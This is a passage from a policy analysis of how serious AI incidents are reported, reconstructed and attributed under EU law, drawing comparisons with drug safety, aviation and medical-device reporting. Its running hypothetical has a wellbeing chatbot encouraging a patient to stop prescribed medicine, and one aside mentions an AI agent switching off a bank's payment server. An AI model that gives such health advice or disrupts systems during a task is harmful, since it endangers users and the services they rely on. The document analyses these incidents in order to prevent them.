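For signatories of the Code of Practice, the threshold is lower. Under Measure 9.3, they must report if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that their model led to the harm. The Code does not set a percentage. In the woman's case, a record of the harmful reply, the name of the model and a doctor's opinion that stopping the medicine made her ill would probably be enough. A signatory that waited for laboratory test results could miss its deadline.

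### What the report must contain

Measure 9.2 lists nine kinds of information. Signatories must include the first seven in the initial report and all nine in the final one. This is where each would normally come from if another company built the product:

| Information | Does only a downstream party hold it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Yes, as a rule; the model provider may have the time of the request |
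| 2. The harm and the victim | Yes |
| 3. The chain of events | Mostly; the model provider may have the model's part |
| 4. The model involved | No, if the model provider can match the incident to an account; otherwise yes |
| 5. Material showing the model's involvement | Often; the model provider may have logs |
| 6. The model provider's response | No |
| 7. Its recommendations to authorities | No |
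| 8. Root causes, including the outputs, the inputs and any failed safeguards | Partly; the firm has its instructions and retrieved documents, the model provider its test results |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | No, but the firm may know of more cases |

The fields in the Commission's November 2025 form for model providers follow the information the Code requires, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law firm act legal suggests that the form lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

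Identifying "the model involved" can require more than a product name. Samwald and colleagues explain in the Code's glossary that the same model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A report that named only the model family would leave investigators unsure which version to test.

The root-cause analysis is due only in the final report, which gives the model provider time to ask the firm for the instructions it gave the model. But the Code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures. A provider could add a filter that blocks advice to stop taking medicines, send its final report and record that it never saw the firm's instructions. It would still have to show that it had investigated the causes.

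Providers may combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting deadlines. Combining them could help the AI Office recognise a flaw that has caused serious harm in several of the fifty products, but only if the provider sees the connection between the incidents.

The form for high-risk systems is less helpful for tracing a model. The European Commission's draft *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) asks for the "likely causality" and later for possible root causes. Its "Model" field is listed with details such as the catalogue, serial and batch numbers, so it probably refers to the product's model. The software firm could complete every field without naming the general-purpose model inside its assistant. The form also states that submitting it is not a conclusion that the system caused or contributed to the incident.

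### Reconstructing what happened

An investigator would normally start with the logs:

1. Collect the records of everyone in the chain, including the app, the reseller, the model provider and the deployer.
2. Match them by request number, or by time after correcting for differences between the companies' clocks.
3. Identify which model and version answered each message.
4. Rebuild the complete input, with the system prompt used that day, the earlier messages, any retrieved documents and the tool results.
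5. Compare the model's output with what the user saw and did.

Logs are sometimes enough to show an investigator where to look first. The log of an emergency call might show, for example, that the speech model wrote "test pain" when the caller said "chest pain". But logs are often missing under zero data retention, which can make the fourth step impossible.

One side's records may not even identify the model, as Hugging Face discovered after the July intrusion.

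### Replaying the conversation

Once the input is complete, the investigator can send it to the same model again. A single replay proves little because language models usually generate text partly at random. Even with this randomness turned off, small differences in how servers process requests can change an answer. The investigator therefore repeats the test many times with the original settings and counts how often the harmful reply appears.

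The number of replays limits what the test can find. If a model gives a harmful reply 1% of the time, 200 replays have about a 13% chance of producing no harmful replies. Even if none of the 200 replies is harmful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an app might produce 150 harmful replies in 10,000 similar conversations.

Some of the Code's standards for evaluating models would also improve replays. Samwald and colleagues mention large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and repeated tests that vary individual parts of the setup. They also suggest blinding the people who judge the results, which in a replay would mean not telling them which version of the product wrote a reply.

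Replays can also fail for practical reasons. If the model provider has retired the old version, only the provider can still run it, and only if it kept a copy. Replaying an AI agent also requires a closed test environment with recorded tool results, because the agent might otherwise switch off the bank's payment server again.

Next, the investigator can replace the model, the instructions, the retrieved documents or the filter one at a time, restoring each before changing another. If the harmful reply disappears when the correct medicine leaflet replaces the wrong one, the database probably contributed. The investigator should also test combinations, because two components may be dangerous only together.

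For high-risk systems, the firm should run these tests on a copy. Under Article 73(6), it must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft gives software updates, changed settings and modified log files as examples of such alterations. But the rule binds only the provider of the high-risk system. The model provider can update its model under the same name without breaking the rule, and the firm's system may then behave differently.

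### Identifying an unknown model

If nobody can say which model a product uses, an investigator can try model fingerprinting. One method is to send the product a fixed set of unusual questions and compare its replies with those of known models. Another works only if the model provider has already trained the model to give a secret answer to a secret question. If the investigator can obtain the model's weights, comparing them with a published model's weights usually gives stronger evidence.

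Fingerprinting would be most useful for open models, whose records are often poor. But even an accurate test can produce many false matches when there are many candidates. Suppose a test recognises the right model 95% of the time and wrongly matches each other model 1% of the time. With 50 equally likely candidates, it produces an average of 0.95 correct matches and 0.49 false ones, so about a third of its matches are wrong. A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is hard to ensure because models that share an ancestor may behave alike, and a model trained on another's answers may behave like that model.

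The firm's instructions and filters can also make it harder to identify the model. A fingerprint taken in April identifies the model the product uses at that time, which may not be the one it used on the night of the conversation.

### The wellbeing chatbot in 200 replays

Suppose the firm has complete logs of the woman's conversations and can still use the original model. It replays the last conversation 200 times, up to the point where she asks whether she can stop taking her medicine. In 30 of the replays, the chatbot encourages her to stop. The firm then substitutes another company's model, leaves everything else unchanged, and gets the harmful reply in 6 of 200 replays.

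The rates are 15% and 3%, so the difference is 12 percentage points. The attributable share is the part of the first rate that exceeds the second:

(0.15 − 0.03) / 0.15 = 0.80, or 80%.

Four-fifths of the original model's harmful replies are in excess of what the other model would have produced. Both the difference and this attributable share are considerably uncertain, because each model had only 200 replays. The 95% confidence interval is about 6.5 to 17.5 percentage points for the difference and about 53% to 91% for the attributable share. The original model very probably does worse than the other model on this conversation.

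But the 80% depends on the model chosen for comparison. If the comparison were with a third model that gave the harmful reply in 24 of 200 replays, the share would be only 20%, and the original model would look much less to blame even though its behaviour was the same.

The firm's instructions may matter just as much. Suppose the firm had told the chatbot to "support the user's decisions", and now repeats both tests with neutral instructions:

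| Model | Instructions | Harmful replies in 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 30 | 15% |
| Other | Original | 6 | 3% |
| Original | Neutral | 4 | 2% |
| Other | Neutral | 2 | 1% |

Changing the model removes 80% of the harmful replies, and changing the instructions removes 87%. These shares total more than 100% because most of the harmful replies need both the original model and the original instructions. The model provider and the firm could each truthfully blame the other's contribution. Either could also have prevented most of these replies alone, which is a good reason to tell both.

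None of these figures is the probability that the model caused the woman's illness, because the replays start from a conversation that the original model helped to write. A different model would have answered her differently all month, and she might never have asked the question.

The tests also measure only what the chatbot writes, so they cannot show how likely she was to stop taking her medicine after each reply. Those estimates would have to come from her own account, her earlier messages and perhaps her doctor, who must also judge whether stopping the medicine made her ill. Suppose a psychologist estimates that she had a 60% chance of stopping after the harmful reply and would have had a 40% chance after a cautious one. If the cautious reply would never have made her stop when the harmful one would not, the chance that the harmful reply made the difference, given that she stopped, is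 (60 − 40) / 60, or about 33%.

A signatory would probably still have to report the case, because a one-in-three chance is a reasonable ground for suspicion. A court deciding whether to award her compensation may require a higher probability.

### Claims under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, lets injured people claim compensation for defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026). It would cover both of the firm's products because they go on sale in 2028 or later.

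The Directive treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. The firm is the manufacturer of the wellbeing app. The model is probably a component, since the definition includes intangible items that a manufacturer integrates into its product or connects to it. If the model is defective and makes the app defective, the woman can claim from the firm, the model provider or both, and either may have to pay her in full. The company that pays can try to recover money from the other.

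The Directive does not cover every serious incident. A person can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and certain damage to property or data, but not for discrimination alone. The firm might also argue that the chatbot only gave the woman information, which is not a product under the Directive. The examples in the recital are e-books and media files. A chatbot that composes personal advice is less like a book, but a court may have to decide whether that advice counts as information.

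The woman has to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The replays would help her, but the other model's 3% would not be enough on its own, because the existence of a better product does not prove a defect. She would have to argue that a wellbeing app is less safe than the public is entitled to expect if it encourages patients to stop a prescribed medicine in 15% of such conversations.

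The Court of Justice's 2015 ruling in *Boston Scientific*, on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators, offers some support. According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, a court could treat a device as defective without proof that it had failed if it belonged to a group with a significantly higher failure rate than normal. Two copies of the same model version are even more alike than two pacemakers from one factory, but customers may give them different instructions. The ruling also concerns whether a product is defective, not whether the defect caused an injury.

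The Directive also makes proof easier through presumptions, which the defendant can rebut:

- **Defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- **Causal link.** The court presumes a link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
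- **Either or both.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely.

The last presumption could matter most for AI. A claimant does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes the link hard to prove. But if the psychologist's estimate of 33% is right, the woman probably could not show even a likely link.

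To obtain evidence, the woman must first present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose the evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties, so if she sues only the firm, her access to the model provider's test results depends on national law. This gives her a reason to sue both companies, if she knows whose model the app uses.

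National laws may also differ on the scope of disclosure and on the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Faegre Drinker found in June 2026 that draft laws already differed on both.

The Commission also proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Part of that debate is how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI product, which Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses with the Socialist member Brando Benifei.

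### Whether liability makes companies share evidence

The firm can be liable to the woman even if the defect was in the model, because a manufacturer is also liable for defective components that it integrates. Blaming the model mainly helps the firm recover money from the model provider afterwards, and the liability cap in their contract may limit the amount. The firm therefore has a reason to collect evidence about the model, but not necessarily to send it to the provider in the first week.

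The model provider is in a similar position. A component maker avoids liability if it proves that the defect comes from the design of the finished product. The table of replays would let the provider attribute the defect to the firm's instructions, so it wants to see those instructions but may prefer not to reveal its own tests. An early exchange of evidence could help either company in court.

Liability law gives companies reasons both to keep logs and to delete them. A court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it has, which slightly favours companies that delete their logs quickly. But if the law requires a product to keep logs and the product cannot, the court presumes that it is defective. This could apply to the emergency-call assistant, which is high-risk, but probably not to the wellbeing app. A company without logs also lacks the evidence it needs to defend itself or to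 recover money from the model provider. Missing records could also help the woman show that proof is excessively difficult.

The companies' best financial reason to share information is to prevent further injuries, which could lead to more claims. A manufacturer remains liable after the sale for software under its control, including for a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. If it can't correct the model itself, it needs the provider's help. The correction alone will not count against the companies, since a recital states that an update does not in itself show that the earlier version was defective. Latham & Watkins says that companies that fail to report incidents under the AI Act may also face civil claims from affected users.

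The prospect of liability probably encourages companies to investigate incidents but discourages them from sharing the results early. Lawsuits are also too slow to replace incident reports. The woman has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about her injury, the defect and the company responsible. If she learns in April 2029 that the firm's app was defective, she could wait until April 2032 to sue the firm, and perhaps longer to sue a model provider whose name she does not yet know. By then, thousands of other people could have asked the same model about their medicines.

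Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by preventing claimants from using an early incident notice as evidence of a defect, while leaving the underlying logs open to disclosure. The Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not prevent that use, because a voluntary code cannot decide what evidence a court may consider.

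## How drug safety and aviation pass reports up the supply chain

EU law on medicines, aircraft and medical devices already provides channels for reporting harm to the company that can correct the product, and researchers have measured how many cases those channels miss. The woman in the example became ill after a chatbot encouraged her to stop taking a medicine. If the medicine itself had made her ill, her doctor would have had a form for reporting it, and the company that sells the medicine could then have read the report.

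### From a patient to the drug company

Each medicine in the EU has a marketing authorisation holder, the company permitted to sell it. *Directive 2001/83/EC* requires this company to monitor the medicine's safety for as long as it is on sale, a task known as pharmacovigilance. The company must also employ a qualified person in the EU who is responsible for the monitoring.

Patients, doctors and pharmacists can report a suspected side effect to the company or to the national medicines authority. The recipient must send the report to EudraVigilance, the EU's central database, within 15 days if the reaction is serious. For other reactions in the EU, the limit is 90 days. Companies can read the reports that authorities received, so they learn of cases that nobody reported to them. Article 107h, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex (2019), also requires the authorities and the company to inform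 each other when they detect a new or changed risk.

Nobody has to prove that the medicine caused the reaction. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) sets four minimum requirements for a report: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a medicine. An older version of the European Medicines Agency's guidance, since superseded, illustrates how low this threshold is:

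- A patient's age group or sex is enough to make the patient "identifiable".
- The reporter can be a friend, a relative or a lawyer.
- A company that reads about a case in the press must follow it up like any other report.
- If the patient suspects the medicine and the doctor disagrees, the company must record both opinions and may not dismiss the case.

EudraVigilance received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, including updates on earlier cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Companies sent 86% of them and national authorities sent the rest. About 6% originally came from patients and other consumers. Companies also downloaded reports 6.4 million times.

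These rules may change before the events in the example. Taylor Wessing's *The 2026 pharma package* (2026) forecast that the EU would adopt new medicines legislation in autumn 2026, with the main regulation applying from 2028.

### Agreements between partner companies

One company may develop a medicine, another produce it and a third sell it under licence. EU guidance requires a safety agreement when a partnership directly or indirectly affects the system for monitoring the medicine's safety, according to *When is a Pharmacovigilance Agreement PVA required for a Marketing Authorization Holder* (2023), a position paper by the industry association Medicines for Europe. Since February 2026, a company that subcontracts safety work must also require the subcontractor to accept audits and, where relevant, exchange safety data with it. If the subcontractor passes the work on, the same terms apply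 to the next company. The AI Act leaves such clauses to the parties, and standard AI contracts do not include them.

But these agreements direct reports to the company that sells the medicine (the authorisation holder), not to its ingredient suppliers. Medicines for Europe gives the example of a factory named on the package leaflet. If a patient writes to the factory by mistake, the factory forwards the report to the authorisation holder. In the AI supply chain, the authorisation holder corresponds to the software firm that sells the wellbeing app. The model is more like the active substance, which many companies may sell under different names. The database, not these agreements, brings together the reports about one substance.

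### How a pattern becomes visible

The European Medicines Agency keeps a dictionary of medicines with more than 1.4 million entries, each listing the active ingredients. Companies and authorities also describe reactions with a shared medical vocabulary. A computer can therefore count how often a reaction appears in reports about one substance, across all brands.

A simple measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR):

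PRR = (*a* / *n*) / (*c* / *m*),

where *a* is the number of reports of a particular reaction among all *n* reports about the substance, and *c* is the number of reports of that reaction among all *m* reports about other medicines.

Suppose fifty brands contain the same substance. They have 1,000 reports between them, of which 30 mention liver failure. Other medicines have 200,000 reports, of which 1,000 mention liver failure. The ratio is

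(30 / 1,000) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6.

Liver failure's share of reports is six times as large for this substance as for the others, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.2 to 8.6. A common rule of thumb is to examine a ratio of at least 2 if it is based on at least three cases and is statistically significant. If the same 30 cases were divided by brand, each brand would have an average of 0.6, and hardly any would have the three cases required.

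The calculation does not require the number of people who took the medicine. It also works despite heavy under-reporting, as long as the under-reporting is about equal across reactions and medicines. But publicity can distort the ratio. If newspaper articles tripled the reports of liver failure for this substance alone, the ratio would rise from 6 to about 17, although the medicine had become no more dangerous.

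A high ratio is therefore only a reason to investigate. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, from the database and other sources, and closed 894 without confirming them. Its safety committee assessed 60 signals that year, including some from national authorities, and by the end of the year 26 had led to new information for doctors and patients. If a concern is serious enough to start the EU's urgent procedure, the agency must check whether it also affects other medicines of the same type, but nobody has to make an equivalent check for the fifty products built on one AI model.

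### Aviation

Aviation law comes closer to what a model provider would need, because airlines and maintenance firms must report technical faults to the aircraft's designer as well as to the authorities. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 governs reports to the authorities. It covers any event that endangers people or an aircraft, or could do so if nobody corrects the problem, so it includes near misses. A typical report goes through these steps:

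1. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who notices a reportable event has 72 hours to report it, usually to the employer.
2. The employer has 72 hours from becoming aware of the event to notify the authority.
3. If the employer's analysis finds an actual or potential safety risk, it sends preliminary results within 30 days of the original report. The final results normally follow within three months.

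Separate EU rules on flight operations and maintenance also require a report to the designer. An airline must inform the organisation responsible for the aircraft's design, and a maintenance firm must inform the holder of the design approval for the aircraft or component. The deadline is again 72 hours. An engine has its own design approval, so its maker can receive reports directly from a workshop it has no contract with.

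Regulation (EU) No 748/2012 requires the holder of a design approval to have a system for collecting and analysing these reports. If the holder finds a fault that could make an aircraft unsafe, it must inform the EU's aviation safety agency, which can order a correction for every aircraft of the same type.

The law also protects people who report. Employers may not punish staff on the basis of an occurrence report unless they committed wilful misconduct or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. Authorities generally may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only from a report, although criminal law can still apply.

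Suppose similar rules covered the emergency-call assistant, and a supervisor noticed on 2 March that the software had given low priority to a man who then died. The call centre would have to inform the authority, the software firm and the model provider by 5 March, provided it knew whose model the assistant used. In the example, the model provider does not hear about the incident until 2 June. A company that stores prompts for 30 days would still have a record of the conversation on 5 March, but not in June.

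### Medical devices

Regulation (EU) 2017/745 on medical devices requires importers and distributors that hear of a suspected incident from a patient or health professional to forward the information immediately to the manufacturer. They must also keep a register of complaints. If a patient or doctor reports a suspected serious incident to a national authority, the authority must make sure the manufacturer learns of it without delay.

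Such rules suit the way people complain. In a European Commission survey cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who had had problems with a product reported a problem to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and only 10% to an authority.

If the same rule covered the wellbeing chatbot, an app store that received the woman's complaint would have to forward it to the software firm. The device rule requires forwarding only to the manufacturer of the finished product, so the model provider would hear of the complaint only if the firm had a further duty to pass it on, like the duty the Cyber Resilience Act will impose for security flaws in components.

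### How many cases still go missing

*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of side effects that doctors and others failed to report. The median estimate was 94%, and half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%. No later review seems to be as broad, and the rate varies too much between medicines to treat 94% as a constant.

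The figures for punctuality are far better. In 2025 companies sent at least 80% of their reports to EudraVigilance on time, for both serious and non-serious reactions, and national authorities sent at least 70%. But the deadlines start when the company or authority learns of the case, so a reaction that nobody reports never counts as late. The Code of Practice's deadlines for model providers have the same weakness.

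Some aviation reporting is much more complete. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that the US aviation authority receives reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplied most of the reports, and at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff accounted for 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7%.

The two figures are not directly comparable. A bird strike is a sudden event with trained witnesses and often leaves a mark on the aircraft, while a side effect can look like an ordinary illness. Aviation workers would probably report much less reliably if bird strikes were as hard to recognise. The chatbot's contribution to the woman's illness resembles a side effect more than a bird strike, so even a good reporting system for AI would probably miss most cases of this kind. Emergency call centres, which record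 calls and review deaths, might do considerably better.

### What AI law lacks

AI law has four of these features only in part or not at all:

| Feature | Medicines | Aviation | Medical devices | AI systems built on another company's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to inform the maker | Partner companies, mostly by contract | Airlines and maintenance firms inform the design holder | Importers and distributors inform the manufacturer | Deployers of high-risk systems inform the system's provider; nobody has to inform the model provider |
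| Feedback from the regulator | Companies can read reports made to authorities | The authority can order a correction for all aircraft of a type | The authority makes sure the manufacturer knows | No clear duty to inform the model provider |
| Shared identifier | Product and active substance | Aircraft type, serial number and part number | Unique device identifier | No public record that links products to models |
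| Threshold | Suspicion of a side effect | A possible danger | A suspected incident | Actual serious harm, with a link that is at least reasonably likely |

**The duty to inform the upstream maker** would be the simplest to adopt. The software firm nearly always knows which model it uses, even if its customers don't, and it can notify the model's maker without sharing the affected person's name or conversation. Speed matters more for models because they change often, and a faulty version may still be in use in the first week but not three months later. The main difficulty is that general-purpose models have no fixed set of uses. Their customers include two-person companies that have never investigated an accident, whereas airlines hold licences and employ safety staff. The duty also has no effect until somebody suspects the software, so it would help much more with emergency calls than with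 private chats.

**Feedback from the regulator** would reach model providers even when their customers don't tell them about incidents. But the AI Office could not share conversations as freely as medicines authorities share case reports. A drug report can often be useful with only the patient's age group, medicine and reaction, and even these reports raised privacy concerns. After an audit by the EU's data protection supervisor, the European Medicines Agency published rules on which personal details senders must mask or leave out. For AI incidents, a redacted summary would usually be safer to share than a transcript.

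Feedback also creates work. Pink Sheet's *Pharma Frustrated With Revamped EudraVigilance Database* reported that companies complained about having to search through hundreds of reports after EudraVigilance gave them wider access. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* described companies that downloaded reports, tried to improve them and sent them back, which created duplicates. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency assessed more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates. A death involving an AI product could easily lead to separate reports from the deployer, the software firm and the model provider, so all three would need to use the same case number.

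Companies have not discovered many risks through their access to the data either. In a pilot from 2018 to 2025, they sent authorities 61 separate notices of possible new risks, and authorities confirmed only one. The Commission has since dropped the requirement to send such notices. Companies must still monitor the database, and the European Medicines Agency expects them to use data from it when they evaluate a possible risk (*Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466*). The AI Office should therefore look for patterns in reports itself, as well as forwarding them.

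A shared identifier has to work even though models change every few months. Medicines law handles a similar problem with biological medicines, which come from living cells and can differ slightly from batch to batch. Member states must try to identify the batch number as well as the name in each report. For AI, the equivalent would be the exact model version, which the product would have to record with each answer because it may switch models the next day.

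Frequent changes also leave fewer reports for each version. If the substance in the calculation were a model with six versions that shared the 30 cases and 1,000 reports equally, each version would have five cases. The ratio would still be 6, but the confidence interval would widen to about 2.5 to 14. An analyst could still see that problem, but a problem that produced only six cases in total would be very hard to find version by version. The identifier should therefore record the model family as well as the version.

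**A low reporting threshold** helps most where harm is hard to recognise, because the person reporting does not have to work out what happened. The woman's doctor could report that she fell ill after following a chatbot's advice and leave others to investigate. The objection is that the AI Office's small safety unit could not read all the reports. People use general-purpose models for almost anything, so reports could range from illness to a lost job or a failed exam, and AI has no shared vocabulary of harms like the one for drug side effects.

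One solution is to use different thresholds for different recipients. A firm could tell the model provider about any suspected serious harm, and the model provider could tell the AI Office once a link between its model and the harm was reasonably likely, as the Code already requires of signatories. The AI Office would receive fewer reports but would depend on the model provider's judgement. Quarterly counts of all notices, by model and type of harm, would let the AI Office check that judgement and calculate ratios without collecting conversations.

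Since 2015 the European Medicines Agency has run a service that searches medical literature for drug companies, so that several companies do not enter the same case. The service entered more than 58,000 cases in its first ten years. The AI Office could similarly search news reports and incident databases for all model providers, so that each signatory does not have to repeat the search.

### Proposals to copy these systems

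Several US proposals for AI follow these examples. Wei and Heim list a proposal from the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, for "adverse event reporting" like that for medicines. They also list proposals based on aviation's voluntary system, in which pilots and other staff send reports to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation authority generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

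Voluntary reporting would fill a gap. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely used system for collecting reports of near misses. Near misses could also supply far more data than harmful events. Wei and Heim cite one estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events in health care.

The strongest objection comes from the US railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar programme, set up by the railway regulator and also run by NASA. Some later left because they considered it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener to take part, because these companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. AI incidents also involve many more industries and companies than aviation incidents. Labour unions, which help run some of aviation's other programmes, barely exist in AI. A close partnership between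 regulator and industry helped in aviation, but in AI it could give companies too much influence over the regulator.

These objections are strong against relying on voluntary reports alone, but much weaker against a legal duty to inform the model provider, which would not depend on companies' willingness to report. However, a legal duty is less effective if its wording is vague. When US car makers had to give the road safety regulator documents on defects under unclear requirements, some denied that the defects existed or affected safety. Companies could similarly dispute what counts as a "serious incident" under the AI Act.

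Legal protection could make people more willing to report. In a survey of health care providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from disclosure in lawsuits. This is a reason to offer similar protection for early notices to the model provider.
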